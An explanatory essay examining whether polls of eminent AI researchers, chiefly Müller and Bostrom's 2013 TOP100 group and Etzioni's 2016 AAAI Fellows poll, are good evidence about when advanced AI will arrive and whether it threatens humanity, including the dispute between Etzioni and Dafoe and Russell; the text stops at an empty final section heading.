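# Polls of eminent AI researchers as forecasts of advanced AI

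## What it means to poll only eminent researchers

Many forecasts of when machines might match people at most kinds of work, and of how well or badly that might turn out, come from surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers. The largest surveys go to thousands of people who have published in the field. A few pollsters have instead approached an elite sample, a group made up only of eminent researchers, such as holders of an honour or the most cited authors.

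Two elite samples are best known. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts, including what they called the TOP100, the 100 most cited living AI authors as of May 2013. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whom it honours for significant contributions, usually sustained over at least ten years.

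Commentators have used the two polls to support opposite conclusions. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published by the World Economic Forum, Luke Muehlhauser began with the answers of the top-cited authors and argued that AI is an eventual threat to humanity that deserves work now. Muehlhauser then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Etzioni published his results under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", and the bioethics site BioEdge reported them as a sign that specialists were sceptical of Bostrom. Dafoe and Russell (2016), a political scientist and a computer scientist, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the two sets of results did not conflict.

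Both sides of that dispute assumed that leading researchers were the right people to ask. The subtitle of Etzioni's article referred to "the people who should really know", and Dafoe and Russell answered that Bostrom had asked such people too. Whether that assumption was right depends on what eminence measures and how much it has to do with forecasting.

### How a survey of AI forecasts works

A pollster starts with a sampling frame, the list from which respondents are drawn. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, explains in *FAQ* that the frame for the 2023 round was every author the team could contact from six leading publication venues, around 20,000 people. Other teams have had to build a frame from scratch. O'Donovan, Gurakan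 and colleagues (2026) found no ready list of AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, so they collected 43,325 articles from a preprint server, extracted 165,226 authors and wrote to a random 99,516 of them. Pollsters who want an elite sample skip most of this work, because associations publish lists of their Fellows and citation indexes are already ranked.

The response rate, the share of invited people who answer, depends on which responses are counted. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for their survey, which matches the 7,595 people who started it. Grace puts the rate for the same survey at 4%, which matches the 4,260 responses the team kept for analysis. Her own 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%.

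A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who answer think differently from those who do not, an error called nonresponse bias. In the 2023 survey, for example, women took part at about 66% of the usual rate, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, than men did. The results therefore leaned towards the extremes, but only slightly, because women made up about a tenth of the people invited. Grace distinguishes people who never take part from those who take part but skip questions. The first group is harder to study because its members give no answers.

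Pollsters usually summarise the answers with a median forecast, which is the middle answer when all are put in order. If five researchers answer 2030, 2040, 2050, 2080 and 2500, the median is 2050 and the mean is 2140. In a real survey, Müller and Bostrom asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Across all four of their groups, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents couldn't name a year in the past but could name any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the mean.

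There are two standard ways to ask about timing. A fixed-probability question asks for the year by which HLMI has a given chance of arriving, such as 50%. A fixed-year question asks how likely HLMI is within a given period, such as 20 years. Respondents give inconsistent answers to the two forms. In a 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gave each form to a random half of their respondents (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They defined HLMI more strictly, as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-probability group put a 50% chance of it 17 years away, and the fixed-year group put it 34 years away.

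The choice of wording thus doubled the forecast within a single population. Researchers comparing an elite sample with a broader one have to allow for an effect of that size before attributing the difference to eminence. The Fellows poll is especially hard to compare because Etzioni used neither form of the question. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that he asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence" and apparently offered a choice of four time ranges, with no mention of probability.

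### Four ways to define eminence

The most formal test of eminence is an honour, such as being elected a Fellow of AAAI. AAAI usually elects only members who have contributed to the field for a decade or more. A committee of nine current Fellows, chaired by the association's past president, chooses them, and nobody can nominate themselves. Publications and patents count as evidence, but a person can also earn the title through long service to the association. The programme began in 1990, and AAAI says the committee generally selects five to ten people a year. The title therefore reflects earlier Fellows' regard for a long career, within one professional society.

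A citation ranking selects researchers without a committee, by counting how often other authors have cited their papers, which is a fair measure of how useful those authors found the work. Müller and Bostrom took their ranking from Microsoft Academic Search, removed researchers who had died, and added the next names on the list until they had 100 again. They counted citations from all years, which matters because a paper from 1985 has had decades to collect them. Crowded subfields also produce more citations than small ones, so the ranking partly measures age and the popularity of a topic.

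Some analysts measure eminence by years in the field, which are easy to count but are the weakest indicator of quality. A researcher who started in 1980 has seen more than one wave of enthusiasm come and go, and may or may not have learned from it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)*, the paper on the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI, rightly treats seniority and citation count as separate variables, since a person can easily have one without the other.

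Finally, pollsters can pick people themselves. This lets them include an industrial scientist who publishes little but knows the newest systems well, but it also makes the sample depend on the pollster's acquaintances and purposes. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed only "the most prestigious researchers", by which he meant full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or well-respected scientists at big companies. He also required them to have made strong statements about extreme risk from AI or a near-term singularity (a sudden, runaway advance in machine intelligence). That was reasonable for showing that such people exist, which was his purpose, but the list can't be used to estimate how common their views are.

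These tests can select very different people. Suppose a researcher named Helen Marsh is 61 in 2016. She wrote her doctorate on automated planning in 1983, taught for thirty years, organised several AAAI conferences and became a Fellow of the association in 2002. Her papers have 3,000 citations, which is respectable for her subfield but far too few for the top 100. Etzioni would invite her to his poll, but a pollster using a citation ranking would not. Her former student finished in 2010, co-wrote a paper on neural networks that gathered 20,000 citations in four years, and left for a technology company. He might well make the citation list, and journalists looking for an expert would ring him first, but he is too early in his career to be a Fellow and has never joined the association. A pollster who asked both would benefit from her memory of how earlier predictions failed and his knowledge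 of what the latest systems can do.

### The argument for elite samples

Not every use of such a poll requires the respondents to be good forecasters. Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts and that they were not after well-founded predictions. Grace makes a similar point about her broader surveys: people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe, and a survey can refute that claim whether or not the worries are sound. If the aim is to learn what prominent researchers think, one has to ask prominent researchers. The harder case is the one in which a reader takes their answers as evidence about the future. The reasoning then runs roughly as follows:

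1. Eminent researchers know the field better than other researchers do.
2. Better knowledge of a field leads to better forecasts of it.
3. So the forecasts of eminent researchers deserve more weight than those of researchers in general.

The first premise fits common sense. Honours and citations are imperfect measures, but people who earn them usually understand their subject, and a long career gives a researcher many chances to see promising methods stall. For the second premise, Grace and colleagues argue that researchers are well placed to make educated guesses because they are familiar with the technology and its past dynamics. An outsider may not know which obstacles are fundamental and which could be overcome with more money.

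Polling only eminent researchers assumes that a Fellow will forecast AI better than an ordinary published researcher, who already knows a great deal. This is a narrower claim than the easily believed one that AI researchers will forecast AI better than the public. If the benefit of knowledge levels off around a working competence, it could be true that knowledge generally improves forecasts and that eminent researchers know more, yet there would still be no reason to prefer their forecasts.

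A pollster who uses honours or citation ranks relies on a list that somebody else drew up, which is a practical advantage whether or not either premise holds. Two of Müller and Bostrom's four groups came from conferences they had organised or hosted, and the people at one of these, on artificial general intelligence, were committed to the view that the field should return to that goal. A critic could fairly suspect such a group of leaning towards early dates, but would find it much harder to make that charge against a group chosen by citation rank.

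### Objections, and the evidence that would test them

Critics can object to the first premise by pointing out that researchers earn eminence for past work. AAAI elects fellows for work going back a decade or more, and citation counts cover a whole career. AI's dominant methods have changed within that span, so a researcher known for logic-based systems may know less about training large neural networks than a recent doctoral graduate. Evidence on this point includes election rules and citation records, which show what kind of knowledge a title certifies, and respondents' current research topics, which pollsters seldom report alongside their forecasts.

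The second premise has attracted more direct criticism, some of it from people who use the surveys. Right after presenting the top-cited authors' answers, Muehlhauser warned that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems and "not experts at long-term forecasting". He cited a retrospective analysis of more than 1,000 technology forecasts, in which models and quantitative trends tended to be more accurate than expert opinion. He conceded that such methods are hard to apply to HLMI, which depends on algorithmic breakthroughs as well as hardware. Grace and colleagues likewise describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

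O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They cite work in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed, and they argue that demanding probabilities hides this uncertainty. Grace answers that policy already rests on somebody's guesses, and that guesses from many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to make the decision.

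Dafoe and Russell give an example of an eminent forecaster who was wrong. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within 24 hours Leo Szilard had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against deference but weak evidence about eminent people as a class. People remember it because Rutherford was so wrong, and Szilard was also a physicist, so both men knew the field.

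Scored forecasts are a much better test of the second premise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from this panel and elsewhere with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts underestimated progress, but they came closer than the superforecasters and the general public. Leaders of AI companies came closer still, though they were slightly too optimistic.

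This supports the idea that knowledge of AI helps, at least over short periods and on questions such as benchmark scores, but it does not show whether eminent researchers forecast better than other researchers. The success of the company leaders may suggest that access to current work matters more than a distinguished past, although they also had commercial reasons to predict fast progress, which then happened.

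Even if eminent researchers forecast better, a poll of them is useful only if the people who answer represent eminent researchers as a whole. Small numbers and age both make this uncertain. In a sample of 30, each person accounts for more than three percentage points of any result, compared with about 0.04 in the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents. Elite samples also tend to be older (Müller and Bostrom describe their TOP100 as "senior and older than the average academic"), so their answers may reflect a cohort effect, a difference in opinion that comes from when people trained. Response rates, checks on non-respondents, and comparisons between generations can help show how representative a sample is.

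Researchers can also compare eminent and ordinary respondents within one survey, so that differences in question wording don't affect the comparison. This shows whether the two groups agree, but not which is more accurate. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, neither citation count nor seniority predicted when respondents expected HLMI. If that pattern holds elsewhere, polling only eminent researchers will produce much the same dates as polling everybody.

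## The most cited authors: the TOP100 group of 2013

The TOP100 was the last of the four groups that Müller and Bostrom approached. In May 2013 they drew up a list of 100 living authors from Microsoft Academic Search, an online index of papers. They then searched the web for professional email addresses and wrote to all 100. Most of the group did technical work, and many were in the United States.

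In the letter, the two philosophers told the professors they were invited for "your prominence in the field of artificial intelligence". They promised anonymity and a form that would take a few minutes. They asked for replies "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", because the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everyone answered. Each recipient had a personal link, which kept out uninvited answers and let the philosophers see who had replied. Those who didn't reply got a reminder after 10 days and a last one 10 days later. Of the 100 invited, 29 answered.

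The other three groups differed from the TOP100 in outlook and standing. The PT-AI group was made up of 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki. Most were theorists, and many doubted claims of easy progress. The AGI group was made up of 111 people who attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012. EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which has about 250 members and admits only published researchers.

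Response rates were highest for AGI (65%) and PT-AI (49%) and lowest for EETN (10%), whose members Müller and Bostrom could reach only through a mailing list. They thought the rates differed because the conference-goers knew who was writing to them, while most of the Greek researchers and top-cited authors probably did not. A few people belonged to more than one group. Each received one invitation, but any response counted in all of their groups, so the 170 responses may have come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

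### The definition and the four questions

Müller and Bostrom wanted a term without a history, so they avoided "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which would have tied the questionnaire to particular camps. They also avoided "human-level intelligence", which they thought would provoke resistance. They chose a new term, HLMI, and defined it by behaviour, as a machine that could match a typical human in most professions. Their invitation was less neutral. It announced that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so a professor who disliked that subject could easily tell what the survey was for.

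In hindsight, they thought they should have explained "most". It could mean most of the professions on a list, or the professions that most working people do. A machine might be able to do 300 out of 500 occupations and still be unable to do the few, such as nursing or shop work, that employ the most people.

Respondents found a bigger ambiguity in whether the definition required a single machine. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page on the website of Müller's conference series, collects the remarks that participants added to their forms. One anonymous respondent wondered whether a separate system for each profession would count, and thought that if so, machines might already have reached the target, depending on how one divides up human work. J. Mark Bishop read the definition as requiring one machine to handle most professions at once, and said this forced him to answer "never".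 The comments are not labelled by group, so they show how participants read the questions but not what the TOP100 in particular thought.

The form had four main questions:

1. Which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI? Respondents could tick any of 17 options, including "no method will ever contribute to this aim".
2. If science continues without major disruption, by what year is there a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that HLMI exists? Respondents picked a year from 2012 to 5000 or ticked "never".
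3. If HLMI does exist at some point, how likely is it that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that, and within 30 years?
4. On the same assumption, how good or bad will the long-run effect on humanity be? Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

The first question was partly meant to make people think about what HLMI would involve before they estimated when it would arrive. Across the four groups, respondents ticked cognitive science most often (48%), followed by neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (about 36%). Today's leading AI systems depend on the last three together. Müller and Bostrom found only one significant difference between the groups, on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software. In the AGI group 46% ticked it,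 and in the TOP100 nobody did. The most cited authors were therefore more sceptical of one speculative route, but the results don't show that they were better at identifying the approach that later succeeded. With only 29 people in the TOP100 group, the survey could have detected only a large difference.

Questions three and four are awkward for sceptics to answer. Tom Ziemke, who doubted that HLMI was possible, complained that the form made non-believers assume it would exist and that their answers would be very hard to interpret. Someone who thinks HLMI is impossible may still enter numbers about its consequences, and those numbers count the same as anyone else's.

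### What the four groups answered

The figures below come from Müller and Bostrom. The years and the superintelligence figures are medians unless marked otherwise, and the impact figures are means.

| | PT-AI | AGI | EETN | TOP100 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 43 of 88 | 72 of 111 | 26 of 250 | 29 of 100 | 170 of 549 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |
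| 90% chance of HLMI | 2080 | 2065 | 2093 | 2070 | 2075 |
| 50% chance of HLMI (mean year) | 2092 | 2073 | 2097 | 2072 | 2081 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | 60% | 90% | 55% | 50% | 75% |
| Impact extremely good | 17% | 28% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| Impact on balance good | 24% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 28% |
| Impact more or less neutral | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% | 17% |
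| Impact on balance bad | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Impact extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% | 18% |

Comparing the TOP100 with EETN helps show whether eminent researchers made different forecasts. Both groups consisted largely of technical researchers with no special attachment to the idea of general AI, but the Greek members needed only to have published in the field. The two groups gave the same median year for a 50% chance of HLMI. They also put nearly the same weight on the two good outcomes together (60% for the TOP100, 61% for EETN) and on the two bad ones (21% and 19%). They differed most clearly on the year for a 90% chance, which was 2070 for the TOP100 and 2093 for EETN. Both groups were small, and a Greek professional body does not represent the whole field well, but the comparison gives little reason to think that the most cited researchers'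 forecasts were very different from those of ordinary researchers.

The AGI group differed from the TOP100 much more sharply. Its members expected HLMI to arrive ten years earlier than the TOP100 did and thought superintelligence would very probably follow within 30 years, while the TOP100 saw an even chance. They also gave existential catastrophe three times the probability. The groups' answers therefore varied more with outlook than with rank. Müller and Bostrom noticed the same divide on the question of impact, where the two groups they called "theoretical", PT-AI and AGI, were much more pessimistic than the two "technical" ones.

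In the median TOP100 member's forecast, the chance of HLMI rises from 10% to 50% over 26 years, and then to 90% in only 20 more. That is a confident forecast for a technology nobody knew how to build. However, Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher who took part in the survey, called "unknown unknowns" the most important factor in judging when HLMI might come. He compared AI with David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics, which looked plausible in 1900 but far less so by 1935, after Kurt Gödel had found an unexpected barrier.

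Müller and Bostrom also obtained unpublished results of a vote at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. Many prominent researchers attended, including every living participant in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI research began. The organisers asked when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 41% said more than 50 years away and another 41% said never. Seven years later, half of the TOP100 respondents who named a year gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within about 37 years. Some opinions may have changed in between, but the two results can't be read as a trend, because simulating "every other aspect of human intelligence" is far more demanding than the ability to carry out most human professions, and the Dartmouth audience also included graduate students and theorists.

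### How the averages came out as they did

The survey's overall median of 2040 for a 50% chance largely reflects the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 responses (42%) and had a median of 2040 itself. The other groups' medians were 2048, 2050 and 2050. A pooled median must fall between the lowest and highest group medians, so without the AGI group the overall figure would have been between 2048 and 2050. The AGI group's high response rate and early dates therefore brought the overall median forward by eight to ten years.

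AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a widely available summary, mistakenly lists the medians for all four groups combined (2022, 2040 and 2075) as those of the TOP100. The correct figures in the paper are 2024, 2050 and 2070. A reader of the summary would conclude that the most cited authors agreed with the AGI conference-goers about the 50% date, but the two groups' medians were ten years apart.

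The TOP100's mean year for a 50% chance was 2072, 22 years after its median. Very late answers raised the mean in all four groups, and in a group this small a single one is enough to create the gap. If 28 people had answered 2050 and one had answered 2688, the mean would be 2072. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread, would be a little under 120 years, close to the 110 that Müller and Bostrom report. The real answers were certainly more varied, but one or two very distant dates could account for most of the gap between the mean and the median. The median is a much better guide to what a typical member thought.

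Müller and Bostrom left anyone who ticked "never" out of both figures. That was reasonable for a mean, because "never" is not a number, but a median could have counted those answers as later than any date. Across all four groups, 2 people ticked "never" for a 10% chance, 7 for a 50% chance and 28 for a 90% chance.

Leaving out 28 of the 170 people probably affects the median, though leaving out 7 makes little difference. The paper does not give a separate count of "never" answers for the TOP100. If its members ticked "never" as often as everyone else, about five of the 29 did so at the 90% level, and 2070 is the median of the other 24 answers. Including those five would move the median from between the 12th and 13th earliest answers to the 15th, which is probably a later year. The 2070 figure is best read as the median answer of those who thought the 90% level would be reached at some point.

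### The people who did not answer

Sceptics could also drop out of the results by refusing to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since at least the early 1970s, told Müller and Bostrom that he would not think of answering "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. He thought any talk of imminent superintelligence showed a failure to understand how AI research had gone. Dreyfus had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, so he belonged to the PT-AI group, and his refusal is not evidence about the TOP100. But it does show why reminders may fail with sceptics who object to the premise of the survey.

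To find out whether such people had skewed the results, the surveyors picked non-respondents at random, 17 from the TOP100 and 11 from PT-AI, and urged them by personal email to answer. Two of the 17 and one of the 11 did. The surveyors left out AGI, because it seemed biased in the opposite direction, and EETN, because they couldn't tell who had replied.

Both TOP100 members who responded late expected HLMI earlier than the group had. Müller and Bostrom published only the differences from the group's figures, but these imply that the two averaged 2015 for a 10% chance, 2025 for 50% and 2030 for 90%. The PT-AI respondent who replied late gave later dates than that group's medians, by 55 years for a 50% chance. Müller and Bostrom concluded that the sample was too small for a confident judgement, but that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later.

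That wording is fair, but it offers limited reassurance. If two thirds of the TOP100 members who hadn't responded expected HLMI later than the published median, two of them picked at random would still both give earlier dates one time in nine. The two who answered the follow-up weren't picked at random either. They were the easiest to persuade of the 17 people approached, and someone with Dreyfus's opinion of the exercise would almost certainly have been among the 15 who still didn't answer. The follow-up makes it unlikely that nearly all the nonrespondents expected HLMI much later, but it is very weak evidence against a milder bias in the same direction, and 71 of the 100 had not answered the original invitation. A later section covers the margin of error for the 29 who did.

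### From 29 replies to "the world's top-cited" scientists

Writers who publicised the results often described the group by the list it came from. In his article for the World Economic Forum, Muehlhauser called the survey one of "the world's top-cited living AI scientists" and did not mention that 29 of them had answered. He reported the impact figures accurately, including the 40% for "on balance good" and the 8% for existential catastrophe. He also wrote, defensibly, that AI scientists "strongly expect" HLMI this century but find it hard to say when. He went too far in adding that they expected superintelligence to follow within a few decades, since the median TOP100 respondent gave it only a 50% chance of following within 30 years.

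In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom say they wanted to know what "the best experts" think, but they give results for all 170 responses, including a chance of about one in three that the outcome is bad or extremely bad. For the TOP100 alone, the figure was about one in five (21%). A reader who takes the abstract as the opinion of the field's most eminent people will therefore think those people were more pessimistic than they were.

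The paper does not contain the claim about the TOP100 that mattered most in later argument. Dafoe and Russell, who cited the group in arguing against Etzioni in 2016, wrote that more than half of its respondents saw at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad", which would mean at least 15 of the 29.

Confirming this would require the individual answers, not just the published averages. The two bad outcomes have means of 13% and 8%, which add up to 21%, but very different sets of answers could produce that total. The claim would be true of all 29 respondents if everyone had said 21%, but of only six if six had said 80% and the other 23 had said between 5% and 6%. The claim is plausible, because it amounts to saying that the median was 15% or more, and answers of this kind usually have a median somewhat below the mean.

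Most of the 21% that the TOP100 gave to bad outcomes went to "on balance bad" rather than to extinction, and that category could include a world with very unequal wealth and little work. Several participants had such outcomes in mind. One anonymous commenter on the PT-AI page imagined that a few owners of the technology would be extremely rich and most people would have very little. Another thought the biggest social problem would be distributing the wealth that machines produced. Others saw little to fear. Stephen Muggleton, a machine-learning researcher, blamed the sales of books and films for much of the current alarm. Stuart Russell, who had also filled in the form, wrote that it was "time to grow up" and that the field needed to take itself seriously.

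## The 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows and the dispute over it

Three years after the TOP100 survey, Oren Etzioni polled another group of eminent researchers with a much shorter questionnaire. AAAI sent it on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows in early March 2016. They could answer anonymously, and 80 of them (41%) responded within about a week.

The poll asked one question. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills, and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" He published the results that September in the MIT Technology Review article *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He gave percentages, from which the counts can be calculated.

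| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

The Fellows probably chose from these four answers, though AI Impacts says they may have entered numbers that Etzioni then grouped. If so, he had more detailed data than he published.

Although the poll was anonymous, 44 Fellows chose to give their names. Etzioni listed four of them: Geoff Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning; Ed Feigenbaum, a Turing Award winner at Stanford; the roboticist Rodney Brooks; and Peter Norvig of Google. Their names lend the poll weight, but Etzioni did not report how any of them had answered. Stuart Russell later said that he had taken part and answered "more than 25 years".

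Etzioni also quoted three comments, all sceptical. One Fellow expected superintelligence to take far longer than 25 years: "Centuries most likely. But not never." Another said that programs can beat people at single tasks, but the world does not divide neatly into such tasks. A third called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to compare him to Donald Trump. Etzioni picked these comments, so they don't show how many Fellows agreed with them.

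The third comment also points to a weakness in the question's wording. The question named Bostrom and his book, so a Fellow with strong feelings about him could treat it as a vote on his work. Müller and Bostrom's invitation had the same weakness because it also named the book.

### Etzioni's argument

Etzioni was responding to a run of alarming headlines, which he traced largely to Bostrom's book. He regarded risk assessment as a statistical exercise, so he asked what data the book contained. His argument has five steps:

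1. Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI will arrive come from surveys of unrepresentative groups.
2. AAAI Fellows are leading researchers, and so are the people who should know.
3. Of the Fellows who answered, 92.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come.
4. Anything that far away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".
5. So the experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

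The fifth step is explicit only in the headline and subtitle, which Etzioni may not have written. By 2019 AI Impacts was citing the article under a milder title, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". In his closing paragraph, Etzioni concluded only that the available data did not support predictions of superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon. He also counted "the potential risk of superintelligence" among the valid concerns about AI.

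Etzioni also conceded that surveys have "limited scientific value" because the results depend heavily on the wording and on who is asked. He explained that he used one because Bostrom had. That is a fair way to challenge Bostrom's figures, but evidence that Etzioni considered weak can't support a confident claim about what experts believe.

### Bostrom's use of the earlier surveys

Etzioni had good reason to distrust the figures he quoted from Bostrom, which were the medians for all four groups combined. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, the AI researcher Walsh (2017) attributed the problem to the AGI group's weight in the total.

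In early 2017 Walsh surveyed authors from two leading AI conferences, using the same definition of HLMI. The 200 who completed his survey gave a median date of 2061 for a 50% chance of HLMI, 21 years later than the combined figure of 2040 in Bostrom's book.

However, Etzioni named the philosophy conference in Thessaloniki and the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, but not the AGI group. He complained that Bostrom had not accounted for relying on data collected in Greece. Both groups' median dates for a 50% chance were later than the combined median, so excluding the Greek data would have left Bostrom's figure unchanged or made it earlier.

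Etzioni also left out the TOP100, the group most like his own sample. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gave the group's medians in a separate row of his table. He also reported separately how soon its members thought superintelligence would follow HLMI and how good or bad they expected the result to be. Someone who read only Etzioni's article would not know that Bostrom had data from leading researchers or had asked them about harm.

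Etzioni's complaint that Bostrom omitted the response rates and the question wording is at best half right. The chapter's main text does omit the response rates, though Müller and Bostrom list all four in their paper. But Bostrom did quote the definition of HLMI and the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

Dafoe and Russell's more basic objection to the first step was that the book's case does not rest on the surveys. They quoted Bostrom as writing that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was close. The surveys take up about four pages of his opening chapter, and he advised readers to take the numbers "with some grains of salt". He drew what he called a weak conclusion from them, that HLMI has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, might come much sooner or much later, and deserves a closer look.

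Bostrom thought the respondents had given too little weight to late dates. Their median answers implied a 10% chance that HLMI would not exist by 2075, and he thought 10% was too low even for 2100. Etzioni could therefore be right about the surveys without weakening the book's main argument, which is about what a superintelligent machine might do and why people should prepare long before anyone can build one.

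### What the Fellows' answers mean

The second step has some merit. The Fellows poll was a better sample of leading researchers than the TOP100, with nearly three times as many respondents and a higher response rate. AAAI had also chosen the Fellows for reasons unrelated to their opinions about superintelligence. But the poll could not test whether such people are the ones who "should really know" when superintelligence will arrive.

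The third step is correct as a count, since 74 of the 80 Fellows chose one of the last two answers. But Etzioni did not ask for probabilities, and a Fellow who was unsure still had to pick one answer. Suppose the 74 each saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 and the other six each saw a 60% chance. The published results would be the same, but the average estimate would be nearly 42%. The comments suggest that many Fellows thought the chance was much lower, but the percentages alone don't show that. Similarly, no Fellow chose "in the next 10 years", but some may still have thought it possible.

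The answer "more than 25 years" is also very broad, because it has no upper limit. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2700. According to *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016), many of the Fellows would have chosen "several centuries from now" if they could. This may well be true, since Carmichael had interviewed Etzioni, who had seen the comments, and it is a good reason to have offered that option. Without it, nobody can tell which Fellows expected superintelligence within decades and which expected it to take centuries, and the two groups might disagree about whether to start preparing.

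The 20 Fellows who answered "never" are Etzioni's best evidence. People who think superintelligence will never exist presumably do not fear it, unless they expect some other catastrophe to prevent it. But these Fellows made up only a quarter of the respondents, so Etzioni's claim that few experts see a threat also depends on most of the 54 who expected superintelligence after 2041 not seeing one.

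### Whether a distant technology can be a threat

He tried to include those 54 in the fourth step. The phrase "beyond the foreseeable horizon" was his own, and he had not asked the Fellows how far ahead they could see. It could mean that nobody can tell what will happen after 25 years, in which case the Fellows could not tell that superintelligence would be harmless or that it would not arrive in the 26th year. It could also mean that events so far off are not worth worrying about yet, but he had not asked the Fellows for that judgement about priorities.

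As an example of progress, his article cited an earlier story headed "Google's AI Masters Go a Decade Earlier than Expected", which is also a reminder that researchers can misjudge how soon an advance will come. He contrasted this with the failure of any program to score above 60% on an eighth-grade science test. Both were fair illustrations of AI in 2016, but he admitted that there was no way to measure how close the field was to human-level intelligence, so the test scores could not show that superintelligence was more than 25 years away.

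The last step has the most serious gap. As Dafoe and Russell pointed out, Etzioni "did not ask any questions about a threat to humanity". He asked only when the Fellows expected superintelligence, and a Fellow who expected it in 2060 could still fear that it would be disastrous. Russell himself was a counterexample. He had answered "more than 25 years", which Etzioni counted as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and he then co-wrote an article on why the risk deserved attention.

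Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring catastrophic climate change because the worst of it is decades away. The comparison shows that a distant harm can matter now, but it is less convincing as a guide to action. Scientists understand how emissions warm the planet and what would reduce them, whereas in 2016 nobody knew how to build a superintelligent machine. A sceptic could accept that such a machine would be dangerous and still doubt that anyone could do useful work on the danger so early.

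Much therefore depends on how long the preparation would take and how much warning there would be. In the World Economic Forum article, Muehlhauser and his co-author said they expected HLMI later than AI scientists tend to. They wanted research to begin anyway, because they thought making such systems safe would probably take several decades.

In a later article about how to tell whether AI is about to destroy civilisation, Etzioni argued that certain advances would warn people in time to react, like canaries collapsing in a coal mine. The discussion post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists several of these advances, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that can formulate learning problems for themselves. Researchers can wait for these signs if Etzioni is right, but even 40 years might be barely enough if Muehlhauser is right about how long the work will take. The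 Fellows' answers do not help to settle this disagreement, because Etzioni asked them only for a date.

In interviews Etzioni was more moderate than his headline. When Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* came out that autumn, he agreed that AI could "absolutely" spell doom over a thousand years, but he worried that such talk would distract people from problems such as jobs and weapons. He told Carmichael that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a timescale of 50 or 100 years and beyond. The Fellows poll supports this view of the threat as possible but not urgent better than it supports the headline, though the support is fairly weak because "more than 25 years" has no upper limit.

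### Dafoe and Russell's reply and Etzioni's response

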